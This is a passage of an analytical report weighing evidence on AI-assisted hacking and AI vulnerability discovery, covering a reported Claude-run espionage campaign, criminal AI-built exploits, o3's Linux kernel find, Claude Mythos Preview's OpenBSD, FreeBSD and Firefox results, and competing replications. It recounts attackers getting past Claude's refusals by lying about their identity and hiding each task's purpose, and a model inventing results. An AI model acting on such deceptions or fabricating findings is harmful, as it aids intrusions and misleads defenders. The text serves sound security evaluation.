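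Critics also objected that existing tools had carried out much of the campaign. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) compared the campaign with Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit, and quoted Beaumont saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and thought that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies.

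Anthropic itself reported that the group had relied overwhelmingly on open-source software, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had used no fundamentally new techniques. People disagree about whether this matters. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves "trivial" but found it frightening that the AI had largely coordinated them by itself. That seems right, because using old tools doesn't make a system less autonomous.

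Mitrokotsa's argument is harder to answer because it concerns what the AI added. If a script could have run the same tools in the same order and broken into the same companies, Claude's contribution would have been small even if it issued 99% of the commands. Nobody can rerun the espionage campaign with a plain script to find out, as researchers could by testing plain fuzzers on the AI Cyber Challenge's bugs. Claude wrote exploits for particular targets and sorted stolen data by its value, which would be hard to script in advance, but Anthropic doesn't say how much the break-ins depended on those skills.

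Others pointed to the low success rate, which SC Media put at roughly 10 to 17 percent by reading "a handful" as three to five of the 30 targets. Ars Technica asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether the group would have done better with more people. Answering that would require knowing how often human teams break into similar targets. Some attacks may also have failed only because Anthropic cut the campaign short. It detected the group within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and banned its accounts over the following ten days. Even three break-ins could be worth the effort to a spy agency if they were at the right organisations.

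The attribution to China was a separate dispute. SC Media noted that Anthropic's report did not explain how the company linked the group to China and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the link. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own. She suggested they might have wanted to be noticed.

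Klein and Graham later gave some of their reasons, though Klein said he couldn't reveal everything. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched known Chinese interests. Its members also kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks, and stopped for weekends and at least one Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence by themselves, because other countries share China's time zone and a careful attacker can choose its hours. The infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't described it in enough detail for outsiders to judge. The group's nationality is irrelevant to how much of the work the AI did, but it would matter for a forecast question that required a state-sponsored attack.

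Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that models would give hackers what they want 90% of the time while everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. Anthropic's report partly answers him, because the hackers also got a good deal of nonsense, and they got past refusals by lying about who they were and hiding the purpose of each task. The 80 to 90 percent is Claude's share of the work, not the share of its work that was correct.

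Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does benefit when people believe its models are powerful, and Graham used his testimony to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But LeCun worked for a competitor that released open models, and Anthropic made unflattering admissions in the report, including that its safeguards had failed to stop the group at first and that its model had invented results.

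### Who believed the report

Several experts accepted the basic account. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the automation was "a meaningful shift in adversary capability" even if the techniques were old. Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google, treated the attack as real in his evidence and argued that defenders should adopt the same kind of automation. Lee described the campaign as "something that actually happened" in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS.

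Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Coates cited Anthropic's report as his source and Lee was summarising the hearing. It is still some evidence, since all three know the field well and Hansen's company competes with Anthropic. In Live Science, Seun Ajao, who teaches data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought that details such as the invented findings and the small number of successes were believable, but that Anthropic had probably overstated the autonomy.

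Later accounts also changed some details. CyberScoop's article opened by saying the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of breaches. Lee wrote of approximately 30 US targets, although Anthropic had placed them in several countries. Anthropic's own wording is therefore the safer source for resolving a forecast question about this campaign.

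The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described it, and Claude probably issued the great majority of the commands. The evidence that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of anything more specific is weak. The campaign is also poor evidence that AI could find zero-days in 2025, because Anthropic wrote that Claude had "discovered vulnerabilities" without saying whether any were unknown to the software's makers.

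### A criminal exploit judged by its style

In May 2026 Google described a case in which investigators had much less evidence. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several criminal groups were planning a mass attack with an exploit for a zero-day in a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, but only if the attacker already had a valid username and password. Google reported the flaw to the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began.

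Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and make the exploit. It did not believe that they had used its own model, Gemini, and it didn't name another. So Google presumably had no record of the criminals' prompts and had to judge from the exploit itself, a Python script.

The script looked like a language model had written it. It had detailed help menus, a tidy textbook layout, many explanatory comments like those in teaching materials, and a CVSS severity score that the model had apparently made up. A criminal has little reason to give his own exploit a severity score, and leaving it in also suggests that nobody edited the script very carefully.

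This is good evidence that a model wrote much of the script, but weak evidence of who found the flaw. The script would have the same comments whether a person found the flaw by reading the code and then asked a model to write the exploit, or a model did both. If an investigator thinks these two explanations are equally likely, and that a script would contain comments like these 90% of the time under either one, finding the comments leaves the odds at 50–50.

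Google also considered the type of flaw. The developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Fuzzers mostly look for crashes, and this flaw doesn't cause one. Google argued that leading language models are good at spotting such contradictions because they can work out what the developer intended. This is only weak evidence that a model found the flaw, because people also find logic errors by reading code. If this type of flaw were twice as likely to turn up when a model did the searching, the investigator's estimate would rise from 50% to 67%, which is well short of high confidence.

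Google may have had other evidence that it didn't publish. Its wording would also fit a small contribution by the model, which could "support" a discovery by explaining one confusing function to a person who then noticed the mistake. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* dropped the word "support" and said that the criminals had used language models to identify the flaw. Google encouraged this reading, since a caption in its report says that the criminals used AI "to identify and exploit" the flaw. HotHardware's headline also says the exploit was used, while Google thought it might have prevented that.

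The case is a plausible first example of criminals building a zero-day exploit with AI. It isn't evidence of autonomous discovery, and it was an intrusion only if the criminals used the exploit somewhere Google didn't know about.

### What remains after an attack

Investigators can sometimes learn more from code than they did in the two-factor case. The same Google report describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a Gemini model a description of the screen while it runs. The model replies with the next tap or swipe. Because the instructions to the model are stored in the malware, Google Threat Intelligence Group could establish that AI was choosing the actions during the attack. But the goal comes from a separate part of the program, so the stored instructions don't show how much freedom the model had in practice.

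The victim's records can show how quickly an intruder worked and what it tried, and some behaviour can suggest that a language model was involved. In an October 2025 report quoted by The Stack, the security firm Volexity concluded that a suspected Chinese group was using language models. It based its conclusion on the group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and its "nonsensical decisions", but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it. The victim also can't see an operator read the AI's summary and approve the next step. At most, the records show a pause that could have had another cause.

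Identifying the attackers' software doesn't establish how autonomous an attack was either. Google reported that a suspected Chinese group had used Hexstrike, which connects AI agents to existing hacking tools, against a Japanese technology firm, and thought this pointed towards attacks with minimal human oversight. But heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* described Hexstrike as still needing intensive human intervention and expertise. Both could be right, because the same software can run with an expert checking every step or with nobody watching.

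The AI company's logs are the best evidence of what the model did, but they usually cover only that company's models and the customers it catches. Anthropic had such logs for GTG-1002 but published no prompts from them. In the two-factor case, Google had the finished script and apparently no logs. The attacker could have removed most of Google's published evidence by asking the model to leave out the comments, so a count of AI-built exploits that relies on coding style will miss more careful attackers.

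## o3, Claude Mythos Preview and AISLE: is the finder the model or the system around it?

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model had found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel with "no scaffolding, no agentic frameworks, no tool use". His record of the discovery includes his prompts, the number of runs and the false alarms. Google had much less evidence a year later, when it had to judge from an exploit's style how criminals had found the two-factor flaw. Heelan's case should therefore be a good test of whether a general model can find a zero-day by itself.

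### A model without a harness

Heelan was auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and had already found a use-after-free flaw in it by hand. In this kind of flaw, a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it, although an attacker may have filled it with something else by then. Heelan wanted to know whether o3 could find the same flaw.

He decided which code o3 would see. He gave it about 3,300 lines, mainly the code for one type of request and the functions it calls, down to three calls deep. o3 would have needed that much to understand the flaw. He also explained what ksmbd does, told o3 to look for use-after-frees, and urged it to report nothing rather than something false.

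A script then sent o3 the same question 100 times. By Heelan's count, o3 found the flaw in eight runs, reported no bug in 66 and reported a false one in 28. These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model of the time, found the flaw in three runs out of 100, and its predecessor never did.

Next he gave o3 the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once. But in the other reports, Heelan came across a flaw he hadn't known about. Two connections can share one login session, and when one of them logs off, ksmbd discards the record of the user while the other connection may still be reading it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as *CVE-2025-37899* and links to the kernel fixes and Heelan's post.

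Heelan put the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50. With so few correct results, o3 would get no autonomy level on Lbath and colleagues' scale. Somebody had to read the reports and recognise the real one, and it surely helped that Heelan had just studied a similar flaw in the same code.

A short script repeated the runs, and Heelan did by hand the other work a harness would do. The lack of a harness therefore makes o3's reasoning more impressive but the discovery less autonomous.

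o3 did see something that Heelan had missed. Some of its reports explained why the fix he had proposed for his own flaw wouldn't fully work. He concluded that such models could make expert researchers much more productive but weren't about to replace them.

### How Anthropic searched OpenBSD and FreeBSD

In April 2026, Anthropic described a much larger search in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The search used a simple harness, which starts a container (a closed environment without internet access) holding a program and its source code. Mythos Preview works inside the container through Claude Code, with a prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The agent reads the code, runs the program to test suspected vulnerabilities, and either delivers a report with a proof or says that it found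 nothing.

The harness also divides the search among many agents that work in parallel, each focusing on a different file. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug, and the agents start with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy of the model reads each report and decides whether the bug is real and worth pursuing.

The agents found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked where an acknowledged range ended but not where it began. If an attacker gives a starting point about two billion positions away from the real data, the arithmetic overflows, and OpenBSD treats that starting point as both below the gap and above everything acknowledged so far.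 It then deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashes.

Anthropic ran the harness on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and those runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The cost of finding the bug is therefore closer to the cost of the whole search.

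The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is much simpler and closely resembles the one in Quillprint. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copies login data from the network into a 128-byte space that already has 32 bytes in use. It accepts up to 400 bytes, so up to 304 can spill over the end. The flaw was 17 years old and gave an attacker complete control of the machine without a password.

For FreeBSD, Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to write exploits. The model spent several hours on hundreds of files and produced a working exploit. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of data but had room for only 200, so the model split it across six messages to the server. An independent company had shown that Opus 4.6, an older, publicly available model, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

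Carlini and colleagues describe this as done "fully autonomously", meaning that no human took part in finding or exploiting the flaw after the initial request. That fits A4 on Lbath and colleagues' scale, or A3 if staff had to set up each program by hand. Some browser exploits in Anthropic's announcement don't meet this definition, because staff worked with the model to make an attack more serious.

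People became involved again after the search, when Anthropic triaged the bugs and paid professional security contractors to validate reports before sending them to maintainers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called this impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic had not published the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. The rate is probably low for memory errors, because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects them as the program runs, and Anthropic had not yet seen a false positive in the video library FFmpeg. But no such tool can confirm that a login rule contradicts what its developer intended.

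### What AISLE's small models were asked

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, responded within two days of the announcement. Its founder, Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the competitive advantage lies more in the system and the security expertise built into it than in the model. To support this, he gave small, cheap models the bugs Anthropic had showcased.

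For the FreeBSD flaw, Fort extracted the one function that contained it and asked eight models to assess it for vulnerabilities. Each model got a single request and no tools. He told them that the function handled login data from the network and that the incoming message set the data's length. All eight found the overflow. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters (numbers learned in training) at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill for text.

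The models' results varied much more on the OpenBSD bug. Fort again supplied only the relevant code, but added a hint to consider what happens when the position numbers wrap around, which is central to the bug. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reconstructed the whole chain of errors and got an A+. Kimi K2 got an A−, and the other six ranged from B+ down to F. Qwen3 32B, which got the F, had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the OpenBSD code robust.

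A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the small models the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this test with other models and published the results. Every model found the flaw in the original code in every run. On the corrected code, 13 of 19 runs falsely reported a vulnerability, usually on the mistaken grounds that the length could be negative. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all its runs on both versions.

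This weakens the eight-out-of-eight result a good deal, since a program that answered "buffer overflow" to everything would have scored the same. Most of the models did better than that by working out that 96 bytes of room remained, but several evidently couldn't tell when a check had made the code safe. Fort saw the false alarms as further evidence for his thesis, since a good system would filter them out.

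He cautioned that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search, and that he had not shown that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. When he asked the models how to fit a 1,000-byte attack into 304 bytes, none proposed splitting it across several messages. Some suggested other methods, which nobody tested. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, went well beyond this evidence.

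### Two replications that disagree

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) came closer to a real search. Vidoc, which also sells a tool for finding vulnerabilities, used the open-source agent program opencode with two public models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. It gave the models the file containing each flaw but didn't tell them which function the flaw was in. The model planned how to divide the file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each chunk, with the rest of the code available for reference. In the FreeBSD file, the flaw was in chunk 30 of 42.

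Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD bug every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan, but got only partial results on FFmpeg and another cryptography library, wolfSSL. Vidoc Security spent less than $30 per file. It didn't try to build the FreeBSD exploit, and it didn't report how many false findings came from the other 41 chunks.

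Three days later, *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code-scanning company Semgrep, reported nearly the opposite. Semgrep asked five models to find the vulnerability in the whole file, eight times each. None gave a completely correct answer for either bug. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight runs. It identified the right function for the FreeBSD bug in seven runs, but only after proposing a different bug.

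When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, the models did much better. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified the FreeBSD function as faulty and described the type of bug in all eight runs. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 recognised two of the bug's three components in seven runs and all three in the eighth.

A penetration tester's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, cites Semgrep's experiment as evidence that other models can't find these bugs under similar conditions, and adds that they mostly failed even when given the function. Semgrep's tables don't support the second claim for the FreeBSD flaw. The essay argues more convincingly that recognising a flaw in a chosen excerpt isn't the same as finding it in a codebase, and that many people who cited AISLE's test ignored the difference. One of them was Schneier, who, according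 to the essay, apparently advises AISLE.

Semgrep's experiment is also incomplete because it didn't include Mythos Preview. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, and nobody has published how often Mythos Preview finds the bug in eight attempts on the right file. Mythos Preview might miss the bug most of the time too.

### Why the search matters

Fort's *System Over Model* puts the main part of FreeBSD's source code at roughly 35,000 files. If ten of them contain a serious flaw and a detector recognises nine, its usefulness depends almost entirely on how often it falsely flags the other 34,990.

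| False alarms per clean file | False alarms in total | Real flaws reported | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,499 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 350 | 9 | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 35 | 9 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 3 or 4 | 9 | 72% |

Even if a detector is right about 99% of clean files, 39 out of 40 of its reports would be false. At an hour per report, it would take an expert about nine weeks to find the nine real flaws. For most of its reports to be correct, the detector can raise a false alarm on no more than about one clean file in 3,900.

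AISLE's test on the isolated function could not produce false alarms because it included no clean code. The corrected function was a single piece of clean code, and the models raised false alarms on it in about two thirds of the runs. At that rate, they would raise some 24,000 false alarms across FreeBSD. The real number would be much lower because a newly repaired function looks far more suspicious than ordinary code, but even a fiftieth of that rate would be too high.

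Adding a filter helps more than improving the detector. In the 1% row, a detector that caught all ten flaws would add one real report and leave the 350 false ones. A filter that rejects 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real flaws would leave about eight real reports and three or four false ones. One such filter is to require an input that crashes the program. The model has to be good enough to write that input, and the harness has to run it and check the result, so it is hard to divide the credit for a list with few false alarms between them.

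Repeated runs make the problem worse. A flaw that a model finds once in 100 attempts, as o3 did with Heelan's first flaw in the larger file, has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in 100 runs. But each run also produces new false alarms, and a person or another program has to check them all.

### AISLE's answer to the critics

Fort responded by building the search he had left out. His scanner, nano-analyzer, is a single file of about 1,700 lines of Python. It sends every source file to a cheap model, which writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and reviews its own findings in several rounds. The model can search the code for a word or phrase but can't run anything, and it doesn't choose where to look next.

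Fort first tested whether the scanner could find the FreeBSD flaw when given the complete 1,653-line file. Six models found it in 13 of 18 runs, and they didn't report it in 17 of 18 runs on the corrected file. This partly answers the objection about chosen excerpts, but Anthropic had already published the flaw, and the scanner's prompts focus on memory errors of this type.

He then ran the scanner over all 35,000 files with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. Fort sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the system as the bug Mythos Preview found. Another, a memory error about 26 years old, went to FreeBSD's security team, which had not yet judged how serious it was. Fort says the scans and related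 experiments cost less than $100 in model fees. He doesn't claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD bug again.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran the same scanner on a smaller scale, using Google's open model Gemma 4 31B on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the famous flaw. The scanner proposed 157 candidates and approved 30. Only one of the 30 was a real defect, an unrelated bug that could make the program lock up. In that run, Gemma dismissed the famous flaw, citing a safety check that wasn't in the code. In 17 further runs on that file, it found the flaw every time.

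clearbluejar then added one more stage, in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could reach it. This cut the 30 findings to five. In a separate test the new stage kept the report of the famous flaw in five runs out of five. The surviving five still needed checking by hand, but five reports take far less time to check than 30.

AISLE's strongest evidence comes from its commercial system, which is much more elaborate than the scanner. In April 2026 Fort counted 15 CVEs in OpenSSL, including all 12 in a single security release, and five in curl. AISLE later claimed more than 200 CVEs in total, found with widely available models or systems derived from open ones. Experts and fuzzers have examined OpenSSL and curl for years, and the maintainers accepted the reports. Nobody had told AISLE there was a particular flaw to find, so the objection about chosen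 excerpts doesn't apply.

In *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says his team also ran its system on FreeBSD, the codebase Anthropic had used as its showcase, after Anthropic had finished scanning it. AISLE reports several externally validated vulnerabilities that it says Anthropic "did not find or report". Anthropic may have found some of them without reporting them, because it was still keeping other FreeBSD findings private and outsiders couldn't tell what they included. Two equally good searches of a large codebase will also tend to find different bugs. The result shows that AISLE's system can find real flaws that remained after Mythos Preview's search, which is impressive, but it doesn't show that the system is better.

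AISLE doesn't claim to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits autonomously. Its CVE count can't show how much its staff contributed to each discovery, so the count supports crediting the organisation as a whole, including its models, software and people.

### Dividing the credit

The best evidence on whether the model or the system around it is responsible for a finding comes from comparisons that changed only one of them. There are a few such comparisons, though most are small.

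| What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs | Opus 4.6 replaced by Mythos Preview | Crashes in the two mildest categories rose from roughly 250–275 to 595 |
| Vidoc's workflow, on the OpenBSD bug | GPT-5.4 replaced by Opus 4.6 | Found in 0 of 3 runs, then 3 of 3 |
| Opus 4.6, on the OpenBSD bug | Semgrep's whole-file prompt replaced by Vidoc's chunks | Found in 0 of 8 runs, then 3 of 3 |
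| GPT-OSS-20b, on the corrected FreeBSD code | A single request replaced by Fort's scanner | False alarms in 3 of 3 runs, then 0 of 3 |

The most striking comparison is between Semgrep and Vidoc. If the workflow had made no difference, all three successes would have fallen in Vidoc's runs by chance only once in 165 times. But the two companies judged answers differently. Semgrep required the bug to be the model's main finding in the file, whereas an agent that sees only one chunk has few other candidates to rank first. Still, one purpose of a harness is to give the agent fewer distractions.

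Changing the model matters as much as changing the harness in these tests, so "the system, not the model" overstates the system's role. Vidoc's harness failed on the OpenBSD bug when it ran GPT-5.4. Nobody can say what percentage of a find is due to the model when the same model fails in one harness and succeeds in another.

Anthropic's evidence for crediting a general model is strongest for building exploits. Anthropic used a simple harness that it had also used with earlier models, and it says it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for this work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI found the size of the advance in discovering vulnerabilities unclear. Partners reported many more vulnerabilities after they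 got the model, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models with that budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI did conclude that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can prove a flaw by exploiting it.

A general model can also do badly on a particular kind of flaw. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos ranked 15th of 17 set-ups without a custom harness by the share of known flaws it found. The flaws were the kind that let one customer of an online shop read another's orders. The ranking is rough because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and ran it in a product configured to look for many types of flaw. Semgrep also reported a large gap between models alone and models in custom harnesses, one of which is its own product.

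The case for crediting the experts is plausible but largely untested. clearbluejar's extra stage worked because someone who knew the field thought to ask whether an attacker could reach the code, and Fort wrote that kind of knowledge into his prompts. To measure what the experts add, someone would have to give the same model and budget to people without their training. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic report one anecdote of this kind, in which engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how often this failed, and the engineers worked at Anthropic, which built the model.

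It may soon be harder, even in principle, to separate the model from the system around it. Trail of Bits gave GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, the goal of finding bugs in zlib, a heavily reviewed compression library. According to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), nobody told the model how to do it. The model decided that reading such well-examined code would waste its budget, and built its own fuzzing tools instead. Earlier models given the same goal tended to read the code and flag whatever looked suspicious. Trail of Bits credits the result to the model together with /goal, a feature of the software around it. The model did a small part of the work that teams in the AI Cyber Challenge had done for their models, so a rule that credits the surrounding software's share to its human builders would no longer clearly apply.

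## Firefox, curl and OpenAI's "Critical" level: how severe and exploitable must a bug be?

Firefox 150, which Mozilla released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found. On 6 May, curl's maintainers received a report from a scan by the same model, which listed five vulnerabilities. They accepted one and rated it low severity. The gap comes partly from differences in the software and in how people ran the model, and partly from what each project counts as a vulnerability. Neither number measures how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited.

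### From a crash to control of a computer

Crashing Quillprint with the 400-byte label is only the start of an attack. The surplus bytes damage neighbouring memory more or less blindly, and the program crashes when it tries to use the damaged values. To get further, the attacker needs to control the memory, choosing which values to change and what to put there. A useful target is the stored address where the processor continues after copying the label, because an attacker who can set it decides what the program does next.

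Operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can write to memory may not know where anything is and often needs a second flaw that leaks an address. Operating systems also block data from running as code, which attackers get around by combining fragments of the program's own instructions. If these steps succeed, the attacker can run code with the print service's permissions.

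Firefox adds another barrier by running each website in a separate, sandboxed process with very few rights. A malicious page that exploits a flaw in the JavaScript engine takes over only that process, which is roughly one tab. To reach the user's files, the attacker has to exploit a second flaw to get into the browser's privileged main process, and perhaps a third in the operating system. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a single high-severity bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser, and real attackers generally need to chain several.

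Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times with Mythos Preview. The model found memory flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them remotely. When it started from an ordinary account on the machine, it built nearly a dozen exploits by chaining two to four flaws. In the FreeBSD file-sharing server, by contrast, the usual protections were missing along the path the attack took. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have judged that flaw unexploitable from the source code alone.

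### What a severity score leaves out

A CVSS base score combines how easily an attacker can reach a flaw with how much damage a successful attack would do. Under version 3.1, a Quillprint flaw that lets anyone on the network run code without a password scores 9.8. If the label can only crash the server, the flaw scores 7.5, which is still High. Scorers assume the attack succeeds, so they have to guess whether an attacker could turn an overflow into an exploit. A flaw that only leaks a memory address may score much lower, even though a whole attack chain can depend on it.

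*Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team ThaiCERT, gives CVE-2026-2796 a severity score of 9.8. This is one of the few Firefox flaws that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 exploited, but the exploit ran in a test program that lacked the browser's sandbox. On its own, it would not have given an attacker control of the user's computer.

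Mozilla uses its own ratings, which don't measure exploitability either. A bug is "sec-high" if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A "sec-critical" bug is technically the same, but it is already public or attackers are using it. In practice, Mozilla assigns sec-high when AddressSanitizer reports a recognisable kind of memory error. It assumes that an attacker could exploit any such error with enough effort, and it generally doesn't build exploits to check.

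That policy is sensible for people who have to fix the bugs anyway, because showing that a bug is harmless can take longer than fixing it, and wrongly dismissing one leaves users exposed. But it means that "180 high-severity bugs" is a count of memory errors that look dangerous, and nobody knows how many could have become working attacks.

### What Mozilla counted

The first large batch came from Opus 4.6 in early 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, Mozilla praised the reports for including minimal test cases, which let its engineers reproduce each problem quickly and start landing fixes within hours.

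Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in total, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Roughly 90 of them concerned ordinary crashes and logic errors, so only about 20% described vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues wrote that all 112 were true positives, which can also be correct because a real bug need not be a vulnerability.

Mozilla's own staff found the 271 bugs using a harness they had built on top of their fuzzing system, after switching its model to Mythos Preview. People and automated signals chose which files and functions to search. In each one, the model had to find a bug and build a test case that demonstrated it. Mozilla rated 180 of the bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to do something unusual and complicated. A low bug, such as a safe crash, is far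 from causing harm.

Mozilla groups bugs that it finds itself into "rollup" records in the CVE catalogue, so the 271 bugs don't each have their own entry. Firefox 150 had three of these records, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total is 316 rather than 271 because the records also include bugs from Mozilla's other searches.

| | Opus 4.6, Firefox 148 | Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
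| Vulnerabilities announced | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high | 14 | 180 |
| CVE records | 22 | 3, shared with 45 other bugs |
| Exploits | Two successes, in a test without the sandbox | Mozilla generally builds none |

The older model would lead by 22 to 3 in a forecast question that counted CVE records, but the newer model would lead by a factor of 12 in one that counted bugs. But that factor of 12 compares two weeks of work by a small outside team with a pipeline that Mozilla had spent months improving.

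Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) uses "zero-days" in its headline, a stronger word than the "vulnerabilities" in the Mozilla passage it quotes. "Zero-day" is defensible in the strict sense, since Mozilla hadn't known about the flaws before its own search. But many readers take the term to mean something an attacker could use, and 11 of these bugs were barely security problems.

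Mozilla made 12 of the bug reports public early, so outsiders can judge their quality. One bug was 15 years old and another 20. A third could be triggered by a short web page containing a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a counter. Fuzzing had missed that bug for years. These reports are good evidence of skill at finding bugs.

Several of the 12 were sandbox escapes, which an attacker can use only after taking over a website's process. To imitate such an attacker, the model was allowed to rewrite Firefox's code as long as the changes ran only inside the sandbox. Mozilla's bug bounty has similar rules for people. One of the reports also depends on a "hypothetical" second flaw in the code that decodes images. Mozilla was right to fix the reported bug, but an attacker would have had to find the second flaw before exploiting it.

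According to Mozilla's logs, the model also tried many times, without success, to escape the sandbox by tampering with the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Security researchers had previously escaped this way, and Mozilla responded by freezing the templates. A count of bugs found doesn't measure how many attacks a design change like this has prevented.

People fixed the bugs, with more than 100 contributing code. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The 423 were made up of the 271, another 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 more that Mozilla found itself, about a third of them also with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that there is "no category or complexity of vulnerability" that people can find and the model can't. Mozilla's engineers have read many expert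 reports, so their opinion carries weight, but it is about finding flaws, not how well the model can exploit them.

### Exploit tests and the defences they left out

Anthropic separately tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws the company had reported to Mozilla, asking it for an attack that would read and write a file on the target machine. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, it could set values in the processor's registers, which is close to running code.

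The 181 are successful attempts, and many must have exploited the same flaws, since Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 bugs in total. Carlini and colleagues explain in a footnote that the target was a test program imitating one of Firefox's website processes, without a process sandbox or the browser's other extra defences. Both models faced the same weakened target, so the rise from two successes to 181 is strong evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at writing exploits, but weak evidence about the danger to somebody browsing with the complete Firefox.

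Anthropic's other tests left out different parts of the attack:

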